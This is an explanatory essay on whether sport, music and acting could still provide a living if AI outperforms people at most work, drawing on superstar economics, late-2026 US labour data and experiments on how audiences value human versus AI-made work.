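# Jobs, income and competition in sport, music and acting if AI outperforms humans in most fields

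## What is being claimed about work, AI and human performers?

Sport, music and acting are trades in which people earn money by performing for an audience. Discussions of artificial intelligence (AI) and jobs return to them often, because they look like work that would survive even if machines outdid humans at nearly everything else. Someone who buys a ticket to a hundred-metre final wants to see people run, and a faster robot would be no substitute. The argument built on that observation has five steps:

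1. AI comes to do most paid tasks better than people do, or more cheaply.
2. Demand for much human work falls, and it does not come back.
3. Some demand stays where the human is part of the product. Sport, music and acting are the clearest cases.
4. Those markets reward rank, so many people enter them and few earn a living.
5. Most people would therefore need an income from somewhere else, and perhaps a sense of purpose too.

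Any one of these can turn out false while the other four hold, so each needs its own evidence.

AI that does a job better than a person may not do it more cheaply. In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, the economist Betsey Stevenson points out that people keep doing work a machine could do as long as they cost less than the machine. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that outperforms people across intellectual tasks.)

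Even if AI outperforms humans in most fields, demand for human work will not necessarily fall for good. Steam engines made physical strength less valuable and thinking more valuable, so workers could move into jobs that relied on thinking. Stevenson describes the fear about AGI as a fear that no human skill would be left to gain in value. Even then, comparative advantage, an old result from trade theory, suggests people would still have work to do. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or clean 10 rooms in an hour, while a person can write one report or clean one room. The machine is better at both jobs, but in the time it takes to clean a room it could have written ten reports, whereas a person could have written only one. As long as machine-hours are scarce, it makes sense to leave the rooms to people.

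Comparative advantage is a good reason to expect that some work would remain for people, but not that it would pay enough to live on. Suppose a machine cleans ten rooms an hour and a person cleans one. If the machine rents for 5 dollars an hour, each room costs 50 cents to clean, and nobody who cares only about the room will pay a person more than that, so the person earns at most 50 cents an hour. If machines are so scarce that one rents for 500 dollars an hour, the same person can earn up to 50 dollars an hour.

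Performers matter to the argument because that ceiling on pay disappears where a machine cannot supply the product at all. The economist Philip Trammell uses the term human-intrinsic good for a good or service that counts as what the buyer wants only if a human provides it, such as a race between people. Cheap robots do not directly cap what a sprinter can charge, although spectators may switch to other entertainment. It is less clear that a recorded song or a small film role belongs in this class, since audiences may neither know nor care whether a human performed it.

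A loyal audience would not guarantee a living for many performers. A few performers take most of the money in these markets, partly through the superstar effect (the rise in top incomes when technology lets the best performers serve a much larger audience). Economists also dispute how much total demand for human work would remain. Governments could try to make income from outside work unnecessary by creating jobs. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden, wants to spend revenue from AI-driven productivity gains on creating jobs in caregiving, education and public services, and gives this priority over cash payments, according to the journalists Irwin and Brown (2026) in *1m+ missing jobs*.

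### Three kinds of unemployment

Structural unemployment is lasting unemployment that arises because the economy no longer demands the work people can do. Economists distinguish it from two milder kinds. Frictional unemployment is the time people spend between jobs while looking for work, and it exists even when the economy is strong. Cyclical unemployment rises in a slump, when customers spend less and firms stop hiring or lay people off, and falls when spending recovers.

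According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's explainer *Unemployment*, as a rough guide, frictional unemployment lasts less than a month, cyclical unemployment one to twelve months, and structural unemployment often more than twelve. The bank also warns that the three types can't be measured directly and that they overlap. Cyclical unemployment can become structural when a recession keeps people out of work for so long that their skills fade and employers stop considering them. The remedies also differ, since lower interest rates help in a slump, when firms that sell more hire more, but do little for workers whose trade has disappeared.

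The standard definition of structural unemployment covers a milder problem than the AI scenario. Lida Weinstock's Congressional Research Service briefing, *Introduction to U.S. Economy* (2025), describes structural unemployment as a mismatch between workers' skills or interests and the available jobs. Under this definition the jobs exist, so retraining or moving house can help. If AI did most work more cheaply, there might not be many decently paid vacancies to retrain for.

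### The labour market in late 2026

Mass structural unemployment is still a hypothetical scenario in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put the unemployment rate for October at 4.1%, or 7.1 million people, of whom 2.0 million had been jobless for 27 weeks or more. In November the rate fell to 4.0%, even though the economy lost 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, according to Michael Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). Mary Cunningham, in CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), took the loss as a sign that employers may be starting to pull back because of high interest rates and inflation.

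One month's loss of 6,000 jobs means very little, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics treats a monthly change in its employer survey as statistically significant only at about 122,000. Analysts disagree about why the unemployment rate fell. Rainey says it fell for the wrong reason, which is that people left the labour market, with the workforce shrinking by about 178,000 in November and by 1 million over the year. Guy Berger argues in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026) that the labour force is probably not shrinking yet, and notes that the share of people of prime working age who have a job held at 80.70%.

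The disagreement matters here because an unemployment rate leaves out everyone who has stopped looking for work. If AI were pushing people out of work for good, some of them would not be counted. In October about 6.0 million Americans outside the labour force wanted a job, and 448,000 of those had stopped looking because they believed there was none for them. Adding all 6.0 million to the unemployed would raise the October rate to roughly 7.4%. Even that rate, which includes some people who were not available to start work, is far short of mass unemployment.

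The long-run trend in unemployment points the same way. Hornstein, Kudlyak and colleagues (2026), in *What's Behind the Declining Trend Unemployment Rate?*, remove the effects of the business cycle and find that the underlying US rate fell from 7.8% in 1976 to 4.8% in 2024. Computers and the internet spread through offices over the same period. Part of the fall came from an older and better-educated workforce, though, and a series that stops in 2024 is weak evidence about what AI has done since.

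Hiring in offices gives more reason for concern. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* in November 2026. According to the report, there would be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs if employment had continued its 2005–2019 growth trend. The actual number is about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million, or about 4.5%. The report attributes the shortfall more to people employers never hired than to layoffs. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

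The 1.5 million are missing jobs, not unemployed people, because many who would have taken an office job will have found another kind. The size of the gap also depends on which trend line the researchers chose to extend. Irwin and Brown report that the researchers name higher interest rates and the unwinding of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The finding that best fits AI as a cause concerns entry-level jobs. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it barely moved in the economy as a whole. Even that is suggestive at most, since the industries quickest to adopt AI may also have hired too many people during the pandemic.

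Hourly wages rose by 3% over the year to November while prices rose by 3.7%, so an hour's work bought slightly less than a year earlier. Unemployment was near its lowest in almost two years.

### Jobs, wages and the labour share

Arguments about AI and work often slide between three quantities. One is the number of jobs. Another is the wage, meaning what a person in work earns. The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to people for their work, while the rest goes to owners of capital such as machines, land and software. Simple arithmetic ties them together:

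labour share = (number of people in work × average wage) ÷ national income

If AI tripled national income from 1,000 to 3,000 in an economy of ten workers with constant prices, the workers could end up in very different positions.

| | National income | People in work | Wage | All wages together | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 10 | 60 | 600 | 60% |
| Everyone works, pay rises | 3,000 | 10 | 90 | 900 | 30% |
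| Half the jobs go | 3,000 | 5 | 180 | 900 | 30% |
| Everyone works, pay falls | 3,000 | 10 | 30 | 300 | 10% |

When everyone works and pay rises, each worker earns 50% more, but the labour share halves because total income grows much faster than wages. A falling labour share therefore doesn't prove that workers got poorer. If half the jobs go, the labour share is the same 30%, but five people have no wage. If everyone works but pay falls, unemployment is zero and every worker is worse off, which is roughly what happens to the room-cleaners when machines are cheap.

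Stevenson points to a precedent that falls between these cases, the period from 1760 to 1840 in Britain that economic historians call the Engels pause. Output per head rose, but labour's share of income fell and real wages stagnated or barely grew. The typical person born as the new machinery spread had finished working before the gains arrived. Stevenson thinks AI could repeat the pattern in its early years, because a model costs almost nothing to copy and a few firms may capture most of its value. Wages in industrial Britain did eventually rise, so the precedent is more a warning about how long workers may wait for gains than about whether they will get them.

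The split also matters to performers because it determines who has money for tickets. In the example, owners of capital received 400 before AI and receive 2,100 when pay rises to 90. A singer's income in such an economy would depend a good deal on whether those owners like to spend their evenings at concerts.

### Goods that growth cannot multiply

Even if the owners spend lavishly on sport and music, there is still a difficulty that the British economist Fred Hirsch described in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Hirsch separated goods that an economy can produce in ever larger amounts from positional goods, whose value depends on how a person's share compares with other people's. Growth can put a washing machine in every home without making any of the machines less useful, but it cannot put every graduate in the top tenth of graduates. If more people take degrees to get ahead, employers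 can ask for higher degrees, and people spend more years studying to keep the same chance of a job. Hirsch compared this to a crowd in which everybody stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

First place in a contest is an almost purely positional good. Better coaching and shoes can make every runner in a race faster, but the race will still have one winner. Organisers can create more winners by adding distances, age groups and local leagues, which is a fair objection to reading Hirsch too strictly. But a title is valuable largely because other people care about it, and public attention does not double when the number of titles does.

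Some things that people want from other people don't have this problem. A patient may value a nurse's visit more because the nurse is human, and the visit is worth no less if a neighbour gets one too. Performance includes both kinds. A wedding band can please its guests without being the best in the country, but most spectators have little reason to watch the world's five-hundredth-best professional tennis player. A richer society could pay its champions more and draw many more people into training, but the number of championships that the public follows might hardly change.

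## Why do a few performers earn most of the money?

Limited public attention explains why a sport has few famous champions, but not why the champion earns many times more than the athlete who finishes fifth and is almost as good. In most trades, a small edge in skill brings a small edge in pay. The best plumber in town earns only somewhat more than the average plumber because she can do only one job at a time. Rushton's *S is for superstars* compares her with the violinist Joshua Bell, whose recordings millions of people can play at once. A few violinists earn millions, and a great many earn very little from performing. Classical music is a winner-take-most market, where small differences in rank produce very large differences in pay.

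### Small gaps in quality, large gaps in pay

The economist Sherwin Rosen gave the standard explanation in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly competitive superstars*, he started by observing that top performers have very large incomes and that the people just below them earn far less, although most customers could hardly tell the two apart.

Rosen's explanation is that audiences find lesser talent a poor substitute for greater talent, and that technology lets one performance serve many people at little extra cost. Two slow bricklayers can build the same wall as one who works twice as fast, so a builder will hire the slow pair at half the wage each, but two dull concerts don't add up to a good one. A singer puts the same work into a recording whether a hundred people buy it or ten million.

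Audiences strongly prefer the best performers, and cheap recordings let those performers reach almost everyone. Either fact alone would have a milder effect. If audiences strongly preferred the best singer but she could only fill one hall a night, she would charge more for seats, and everyone who couldn't get in would hear somebody else. If recordings were cheap but listeners didn't mind who sang, no singer would have much advantage. When both hold, the best singer can serve nearly everyone who prefers her, and the others lose their audience. Cutting prices doesn't help them much because, as Rushton points out, listeners mainly give up time to hear a recording, and an hour of the second-best violinist takes as long as an hour of the best.

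A small example shows how strong the effect can be. Five singers have quality 100, 95, 90, 85 and 80, and they compete for $1 million of listeners' money. Each singer's share depends on her quality raised to a power s:

share = quality^s ÷ (100^s + 95^s + 90^s + 85^s + 80^s)

| Quality | Income at s = 1 | Income at s = 10 | Income at s = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $222,000 (22%) | $444,000 (44%) | $924,000 (92%) |
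| 95 | $211,000 (21%) | $266,000 (27%) | $71,000 (7%) |
| 90 | $200,000 (20%) | $155,000 (15%) | $4,800 (0.5%) |
| 85 | $189,000 (19%) | $87,000 (9%) | $270 |
| 80 | $178,000 (18%) | $48,000 (5%) | $13 |

The exponent s measures how easily audiences can all choose the same performer. A low s describes something like five singers in five towns before recording, when most people went to hear whoever was nearby. At a high s, anyone can listen to anyone, so a slight preference that most people share decides where nearly all the money goes. The singers' abilities are the same in every column, with the best 1.25 times as good as the worst. The best singer earns 1.25 times as much as the worst at s = 1 but about nine times as much at s = 10, because 1.25 to the tenth power is about 9.3.

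The number of people who can live from singing also falls as s rises. Suppose each of the five singers has an outside wage of $60,000, the most she could earn in another job. At s = 1, all five earn more by singing. At s = 10, the fifth would earn more by quitting, and at s = 50, only the top two earn more by singing. Even if listeners became richer, spending on the five singers at s = 50 would have to rise more than twelvefold before the third could match her outside wage.

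Economists have disputed whether Rosen's two facts are enough to make anybody rich. *Stardom and Talent* (Adler, 2005), a survey of the field, describes an objection by Lex Borghans and Loek Groot. Suppose two listeners would each pay up to $2 to hear the better of two singers and up to $1 to hear the other. If each singer can serve only one listener, the better one earns $2 and the other earns $1. If both singers can make recordings for free, the better one can't charge both listeners $2, because her rival would win them over by selling a recording for a few cents. She has to drop her price to about $1, so she still earns about $2 in total, while her rival earns nothing.

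The result depends on the tiny audience. With recording, the better singer earns what the quality gap is worth to each listener, multiplied by the number of listeners. A gap worth ten cents to each of 10 million people comes to $1 million. But the objection shows that a star in Rosen's model must actually be better than her rivals. If two singers tied for best, they would undercut each other until whoever won the whole market earned no more than she could in another job.

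### Stars who are no better than the rest

Moshe Adler thinks many artists have enough talent to be stars, but most never become one. In his 1985 article *Stardom and Talent*, he argued that stars arise because people like to follow the same artists as others. People enjoy music or film more as they learn about it, and they learn partly by talking with friends and reading the press. Both are easier when the artist is popular.

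In Adler's account of how stars emerge, listeners pick new artists more or less at random, and one artist happens to end up with a few more followers than the others. Other listeners then switch to her because they can more easily find people to talk to about her, and each switch makes her more attractive still. An equally good rival can't win them back by charging less, because a lower price doesn't give them anyone to talk to. The public also takes her popularity as proof that she is better. Artists try to gain an early lead through publicity, and Adler mentions authors buying copies of their own books to get onto the bestseller list.

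The five-singer formula, where each listener chooses alone, can't produce a star of this kind, because Adler's stars emerge only when listeners respond to one another's choices. If all five singers have quality 100, each gets 20% of the money whatever s is.

The two theories are hard to tell apart in real markets because nobody has a good measure of artistic talent that is independent of success. Adler describes an attempt by William Hamlen, who measured the harmonic quality of singers' voices and compared it with their record sales. Singers with better voices sold more, but sales varied much less than voice quality did, which is the reverse of what Rosen predicts. Günther Schulze's reply that harmonic quality may be the wrong measure for rock singers seems fair.

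The Queen Elizabeth Competition, a piano contest, gives better evidence of luck. Pianists play in a random order, and Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours found that this order affects who does well. They also found that pianists who do well have more successful careers afterwards, so some owe part of their success to the random order.

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) is the most direct test of luck. On a website, 14,341 people, mostly young and in the United States, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they wanted. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the visitors to see only the names of the bands and songs. They split the rest among eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each, where visitors could also see how many times earlier visitors to the same world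 had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads. The eight worlds are like eight reruns of history with the same songs and similar audiences, while the group without download counts shows what people like when nobody influences them.

Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a grid in random order, then in a single list with the most downloaded at the top. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) measures the inequality of downloads with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song gets the same share and approaches 1 if one song gets everything. The eight worlds had Gini coefficients between 0.28 and 0.42 with the grid, and between 0.45 and 0.56 with the list. The uninformed group in the second version had a coefficient of 0.19. Visitors had about a 20% chance of playing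 the most popular song in the grid, and almost a 50% chance in the list. A song in the middle of the ranking had a 5% to 7% chance in both.

The winning songs also varied from world to world. The songs that the uninformed group liked best rarely did badly and the ones it liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Averaged over the eight worlds, success followed appeal quite closely. Outside the experiment, a song is released in only one world, so a musician can't count on getting the average result.

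Salganik and Watts repeated the second version with 2,930 participants who were older and more international, and inequality in the two new worlds was about the same. Different songs won, partly because tastes differed. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds but came fifth and sixth in the two new ones.

Later work casts some doubt on how much of this is imitation. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) reviews the follow-up experiments. In one, Hogg and Lerman found that an item's position in a list mattered twice as much as information about other people's choices. Another, in a supervised computer lab, found no effect of social influence. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) re-examined the original data and found that popularity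 changed which songs people tried, leaving many unheard, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it.

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts showed visitors false download counts. This weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. But crowds can also correct themselves. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how people who resist the majority and pick the better option give later choosers a reason to do the same, so the better option may eventually take the lead. That would fit the finding that the best songs rarely did badly.

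The experiment measured free downloads rather than income, and it included only 48 songs. Salganik and colleagues suspect that marketing, critics and the press make social influence much stronger outside the experiment, which would mean they underestimated the role of luck.

Rosen's theory probably fits sport better than music or acting, because race times and league tables show who is better. But even in sport, talent doesn't fully explain income. Adler cites a study of Italian football in which Lucifora and Simmons found that players' incomes were more unequal than their talent. They attributed the difference to spectators preferring a famous player to an equally good unknown. Both theories imply that few performers can make a living. Under Rosen's, a singer can reach the top by improving enough, but under Adler's, the audience may already have settled on someone less skilled.

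### The arrival of television

Rosen's theory also predicts a superstar effect, in which top incomes rise as performers' reach grows. *Technical Change and Superstar Effects* (Koenig, 2021) tests this using the spread of American television in the 1940s and 1950s, which increased performers' reach while little else changed. Before television, a successful entertainer typically played to a few hundred people at a time. Television audiences were at least ten times larger.

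Koenig's model matches the best performer with the largest theatre, the second best with the second largest, and so on. A theatre's revenue depends on its performer's talent multiplied by its size, and on a scale parameter that measures how quickly serving more people gets harder as the audience grows. If one theatre has four times as much talent-times-size as another, it earns twice as much when the parameter is 2 and four times as much when the parameter is 1. Lowering the parameter has the same effect as raising s in the singers' example. Television lowered it a great deal, because a broadcast costs about the same however many homes tune in.

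The model predicts that pay will rise at the very top, rise less just below it and fall in the middle. As stars serve more of the market, the price of everyone else's performances falls, and some performers leave because they could earn more in other work.

Early television made it possible to test this prediction. Stations had no good way to record shows or relay them over long distances, so they mostly filmed live, near their own antenna. A new station therefore gave a bigger audience almost only to local performers. The government also launched stations in stages, in an order based on fixed characteristics such as population, not on how well local entertainers were doing. Koenig used census records from 1940 to 1970 for actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers in 722 local labour markets. He compared changes in places that gained a station with changes over the same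 years in places that didn't.

The share of local entertainers who earned enough to be in the top 1% of all US wage earners roughly doubled when a station opened, rising by 4 percentage points from a base of about 4%. The number earning between the 95th and 99th percentiles rose by about half, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The number of entertainers fell at every level from the 25th percentile to the 90th, and the number in low-paid jobs grew.

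One of the winners was Korla Pandit, an organist who wore a jewelled turban and whose show ran several days a week on the Los Angeles station KTLA. Readers of the local TV guide voted him the personality most deserving of national recognition.

A four-year freeze on new television stations provides a check on these results. In 1948 the Federal Communications Commission discovered an error in the model it used to predict interference between neighbouring signals. It stopped issuing licences until 1952, so the cities that were next in line did not get stations during that time. If something other than television, such as a local boom, had been raising entertainers' pay in cities that were about to get stations, top pay should have risen in the blocked cities too. Koenig found no such rise. Top incomes also did not jump among doctors, engineers and managers in the cities that did get stations,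 which also counts against a general boom.

The second check uses the end of the local advantage, which came after videotape arrived in 1956 and let producers record a show in one place and broadcast it everywhere. Filming moved to national centres, and by 1970 the extra top earners in the station cities had disappeared. Pandit failed to win a national audience and reportedly went back to teaching piano and playing at events such as mall openings.

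Total employment of entertainers fell by about 13% in areas that could receive a television signal, even though Americans were watching more entertainment than ever. The margin of error is wide, from about 1% to somewhat over 20%, but Koenig found no comparable fall where the freeze had blocked a planned signal. Signals often reached well beyond the city where a station filmed, so some places lost work to television without gaining any stars.

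Koenig also matched lists of television stars from 1950 to the 1940 census. Roughly 60% of the stars had already been in the top tenth of earners before television, and fewer than 5% had been in the bottom tenth. Television mostly magnified an existing ranking. This fits Rosen's theory a little better than Adler's, but it doesn't rule out either, because luck may also have influenced the earlier ranking.

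Census records do not show exact wages above a cap, so Koenig could count the people who reached the top 1% but could not measure how far above it the biggest stars' earnings were. The study probably understates how concentrated the money became.

### What spreads the money out

The most direct limit on concentration is the size of a hall. Suppose 1,000 people in a city go out to hear music each night, they all agree on who is best, and every hall seats 300. The three best singers fill their halls, the fourth plays to 100 people and the fifth has no audience. With broadcasting, the best singer would get all 1,000. Pay would still be unequal with halls, since a singer who sells out can raise her prices, but the second and third best would also have an audience. Rushton expects a weaker superstar effect in ballet, which relies much more on live performance in small venues.

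Work is also spread out because a performer can only be in one city on a given night and some material is local. Koenig found that very few entertainers moved to the new television cities, and that migration could account for at most a quarter of the effect on top incomes. He suggests that early shows dealt largely with local events and so didn't appeal to audiences elsewhere. In sport, many supporters keep following a lower-division club although better football is on television. Their support brings in enough money for some wages, but not lavish ones. Rushton notes that players one division below the top in baseball and English football earn much less than those above them, even though the difference in talent might be quite small.

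Language also divides audiences, and some governments reinforce the division. Adler cites a French law from the 1990s that required 40% of songs on the radio to be in French. Canada required 35% of the music on air to be Canadian. Such rules support more stars, because each protected market has its own. They also make listeners who would have preferred the foreign song worse off, and Adler proposes measuring this loss by how far record sales fell after the laws came in. Adler's theory still gives these laws some justification, since a global star may displace a local one simply by being global, without being any better.

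Differences in taste should also spread earnings among more performers, since people who disagree about who is best will support several stars. The two audiences in the music experiments did rank the same songs quite differently. In his 2004 essay "The Long Tail", the journalist Chris Anderson predicted that the internet would let artists with small, scattered followings earn a decent living. Rushton found the idea persuasive at the time but now thinks it was wrong and that earnings in the arts have become more unequal. People still want to see the film that others are discussing, and recommendation systems that seem to cater to individual taste give similar suggestions to large numbers of people.

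The superstar effect is also weaker where audiences will accept one performer in place of another. Koenig told the American Economic Association, in *Testing the “superstar hypothesis”* (2023), that it doesn't arise where two mediocre people can achieve as much as one very good one. Much everyday performance is closer to that than a televised final is. Wedding guests want a band that can play the songs they know, and few couples would pay ten times as much for one that played them slightly better. The best band in the city can also play only one wedding on a Saturday night, so the tenth best gets bookings too.

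## Will audiences pay more for a human than for a machine?

In Rosen's and Adler's theories, a performer's rivals are always other people. Whether a machine can compete too depends on what the audience is paying for. Software could replace a wedding band if the couple only want music to dance to, but not if they want musicians in the room.

### Three reasons to prefer a person

The economist Daniel Susskind separates the outcome of a task from the process that leads to it. Someone who cares only about the outcome will take whichever product is better or cheaper. People might also care about the process, for what Susskind calls aesthetic, achievement and empathy reasons.

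Aesthetic reasons apply when knowing that a person made something is part of its beauty. Visitors to the Sistine Chapel admire the ceiling and marvel that a human painted it. Some experiments support this. Rebecca Ponde de Leon and Mike White of Columbia Business School found across five studies that art with an AI label evokes less awe and, in turn, less empathy. They suspect that people who believe a machine made a picture don't look as hard for meaning in it.

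Empathy reasons apply when people want someone to feel what they are going through, not just understand it. Susskind accepts that AI can already recognise emotions, often better than people can, but argues that a machine can't share them unless it is conscious. His examples come mostly from care, such as a psychologist hearing a patient's struggles. Performers rarely listen to their audience's troubles, so empathy probably matters less on stage. Still, a song about bereavement may mean more to listeners who believe the singer has lost someone.

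Achievement is a stronger reason to prefer humans in sport than in music or acting. People enjoy seeing someone beat other people or reach the limit of what a human body can do. Running 100 metres in ten seconds is impressive only because a person does it, since a car can easily go that fast. Cycling bans hidden motors even though they would make the race faster. For similar reasons, people kept watching human chess players after computers had become far stronger.

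A tune's appeal doesn't depend on human limits in this way, because people can enjoy it without knowing who wrote it or whether it was hard to write. In music and acting, admiration for human achievement explains only some of what audiences enjoy, such as a violinist playing a very difficult piece live or an actor doing her own stunts.

Susskind thinks these preferences are conditional. Few patients would insist on a human doctor no matter how much better the machine became, and people might even come to admire art because a machine made it. That matters little for sport, but for recorded songs and films a lot depends on how much extra people will pay for the human version and how much better the machine's version has to be before they switch.

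### Ratings and money

Researchers can measure the preference for humans in two ways. Stated preference is what people say, for example when they rate a song or name a price they would pay. Revealed preference is what they choose when they have to spend money or time. Many studies of AI labels measure only stated preference, and they mostly find that people favour humans.

In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), participants rated creative writing lower when they believed an AI model had written it or helped write it, because it seemed less authentic. The researchers tried several ways to remove this penalty, but none did.

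The evidence on music is more mixed. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), listeners gave an average liking score of 3.15 to music labelled as a soundtrack and 2.87 to music labelled as AI. Listeners who were told nothing about the music gave it 2.89, so the soundtrack label seems to have raised scores more than the AI label lowered them. The labels made no significant difference to how intense listeners found the emotion.

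In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), one group of listeners saw correct labels for AI and human music, and another saw wrong ones. With correct labels, 41% preferred the AI-generated version of a calm piece, compared with 72% when it was labeled as human-composed. Of 34 listeners who preferred the calm AI track, 32 thought a human had composed it. According to *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people who love an AI-generated picture also tend to think a human made it.

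These mistakes matter for performers' incomes because a preference for humans can help a performer only if her audience knows she is human. Participants in another Columbia Business School study generally couldn't tell human-made pictures from AI-generated ones, even when they felt strongly that they could.

Stated preferences are also a poor guide to spending. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, measured both in the same experiment. They gave 654 Americans a short biography of the novelist Jason Brown and then the first part of a story in his style. Half of the participants had good reason to think Brown had written it. The researchers told the other half that ChatGPT had written it, which was true for both groups.

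The story broke off in the middle, and participants said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending. A computer then drew a random price, and anyone who had offered at least that much could pay the drawn price and read on. Participants did best to offer exactly what the ending was worth to them, because a lower offer could lose them the ending without reducing the price, and a higher one could make them pay more than it was worth. They also said how many minutes of dull transcription work they would do for the ending.

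People who thought AI wrote the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, which is usually considered a small to moderate difference. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary. They also found the story more predictable and less authentic. But their average offer, about 18 cents, was within a fifth of a cent of the other group's. They were willing to work for almost as long, and they spent only about 2% less time reading, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

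Abel and Johnson also asked participants whether they would have offered a different amount if the other kind of author had written the story. About 37% said they would pay more for human writing, mostly because they find it more meaningful or care about writers' livelihoods. Within this group, those who saw the AI label rated the story half a standard deviation lower than those who didn't, but offered about the same amount of money.

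The experiment has two weaknesses as a guide to real markets. Participants made their offers halfway through the story, but a reader who avoids AI writing might never have started it. They also made their offers in private, while some people may buy human-made work partly to show others what they value.

*No silver lining: Consumer indifference between human and AI production*, a 2025 laboratory experiment by Tom Lane, Harry Pickard and Matthew Walker, reached a similar conclusion. But *Valuing AI Art* (2026), the plan for a larger follow-up, predicted that people would bid less for art prints and haiku mugs with an AI label, so the researchers evidently considered the question open.

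### Paying for what others cannot have

There is better evidence that people will pay more for human work when it is rare. It starts with experiments that had nothing to do with AI. The economists Alex Imas and Kristof Madarász think people want a thing more when others want it and can't have it. In the simplest version of their model, the value a buyer puts on a good is:

value = own taste + α × (taste of the keenest person who goes without − own taste)

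The second part applies only when someone who goes without the good wants it more than the buyer does, and α measures how much the buyer enjoys that. Suppose a buyer would normally pay $10 for a print, and someone who can't get one would pay $16. If α is 0.5, the buyer will pay $13.

*Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023) reports four experiments on whether people will pay more for something when others are barred from buying it. In the first, 118 people stated the most they would pay for a custom T-shirt. The median offer was $2.50 in sessions where everyone could buy and $5 in sessions where the experimenter rolled a die to decide who couldn't. The average offer was nearly 50% higher when some people couldn't buy. In another experiment, 100 people made offers for an art print, and the median rose by 50% when they knew that a computer would randomly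 exclude 40 of them.

Another of the experiments suggests that buyers are paying for other people's envy. Some participants learned that the people who might be shut out wanted the print at least as much as they did, and these participants offered more as the number of people shut out rose. Others learned that those people wanted it less, and their offers didn't change significantly. If buyers had simply taken scarcity as a sign of quality, both groups should have offered more.

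*What will be scarce?* describes a later experiment in which Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for physical art prints and varied how much AI had contributed to the image. Being the only copy, rather than one of many, added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to the value of an AI-generated one. Imas and Mandel attribute the difference to people seeing anything AI has worked on as something it could always make again, whatever the seller says about the number of copies.

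Imas concludes that a richer society would spend more of its money on goods with a human element. In the same essay, he writes that willingness to pay "roughly doubled" in the experiments with Madarász. Median willingness to pay did roughly double in the T-shirt experiment, but his claim overstates the other results.

The 44% and 21% figures measure the value that rarity adds, so they don't show whether buyers would pay more for human work that anyone can have. They apply much better to concerts, where seats are limited, than to recorded music, which every subscriber to a streaming service can hear. Imas and Madarász also show that exclusion stops adding value when people who miss out can buy an equally good substitute. If AI prints came to seem as good as human ones, someone who missed out on a human print would have little reason to envy its owner.

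### Selling computer games against an AI

*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) is the most thorough test of the preference for human work. It set up a small market for computer games, a product that everyone could have, with 1,025 participants across three studies. It tested whether people are better than AI at knowing what others will enjoy, and whether consumers would pay extra for a human designer.

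In the first study, 296 amateurs each designed three games with an AI coding agent. They began with a plain black-and-white game, such as a version of Tetris, and gave the agent three rounds of instructions, testing the game after each. For the AI's versions, the researchers used the same starting games. They asked a language model once to make the game "much more creative, engaging, and fun to play" and passed its reply to the same coding agent. The AI could not test or improve its game.

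The amateurs then acted as customers, stating how much they would pay to play someone else's new game for at least a minute instead of the plain original. The study used the same random-price method as the story experiment, and the designer received the stated amount. A second study recruited 180 professionals, including game developers, graphic designers and content creators, to design games in the same way. A third study offered the games to 549 new customers.

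In the first study, customers would pay $0.47 on average for the AI's games and $0.37 for the amateurs' games. The professionals' games also sold for less than the AI's, by 0.16 standard deviations. Customers in the third study rated the AI's games as more fun, more polished and more creative than the amateurs' or the professionals' games. Even $0.37 for about a minute of play is roughly twice what a minute of a film costs at the cinema.

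Conlon and Schwardmann checked whether the average hid a few brilliant human designers, who would matter a great deal in a market that rewards only the best. They found none. The AI's games were ahead across the range of prices except at the very bottom, although some of those gaps could be due to chance. Designers' games improved after they watched the AI at work, but customers would still pay less for them than for the AI's.

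To test whether customers preferred human designers, the researchers told some of them who had designed each game and left the others to guess. The AI's advantage was 6.8 cents when customers didn't know and 6.0 cents when they did, a difference that could easily be chance. The customers who had to guess couldn't tell the games apart. On average, they gave the AI's games a 59% chance of having a human designer and the human-designed games 58%. Customers who saw the labels noticed them, remembering the designer correctly for 93% of the games. Telling customers that their money would go to the human designer didn't raise their offers either.

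The first study taken alone gives a slight hint of a mild preference for humans, because the AI's advantage was about 12 cents without labels and 7 cents with them. That difference is small enough to be chance, and even if it is real, it wasn't enough for the amateurs to win.

The human designers' games were also partly machine work, because every designer used an AI agent to write the code, and the label said so. If Imas and Mandel are right that any AI involvement makes a product feel easy to reproduce, customers may have seen little difference between a person directing an AI and an AI directing itself. A game that someone had coded by hand over several months might have done better.

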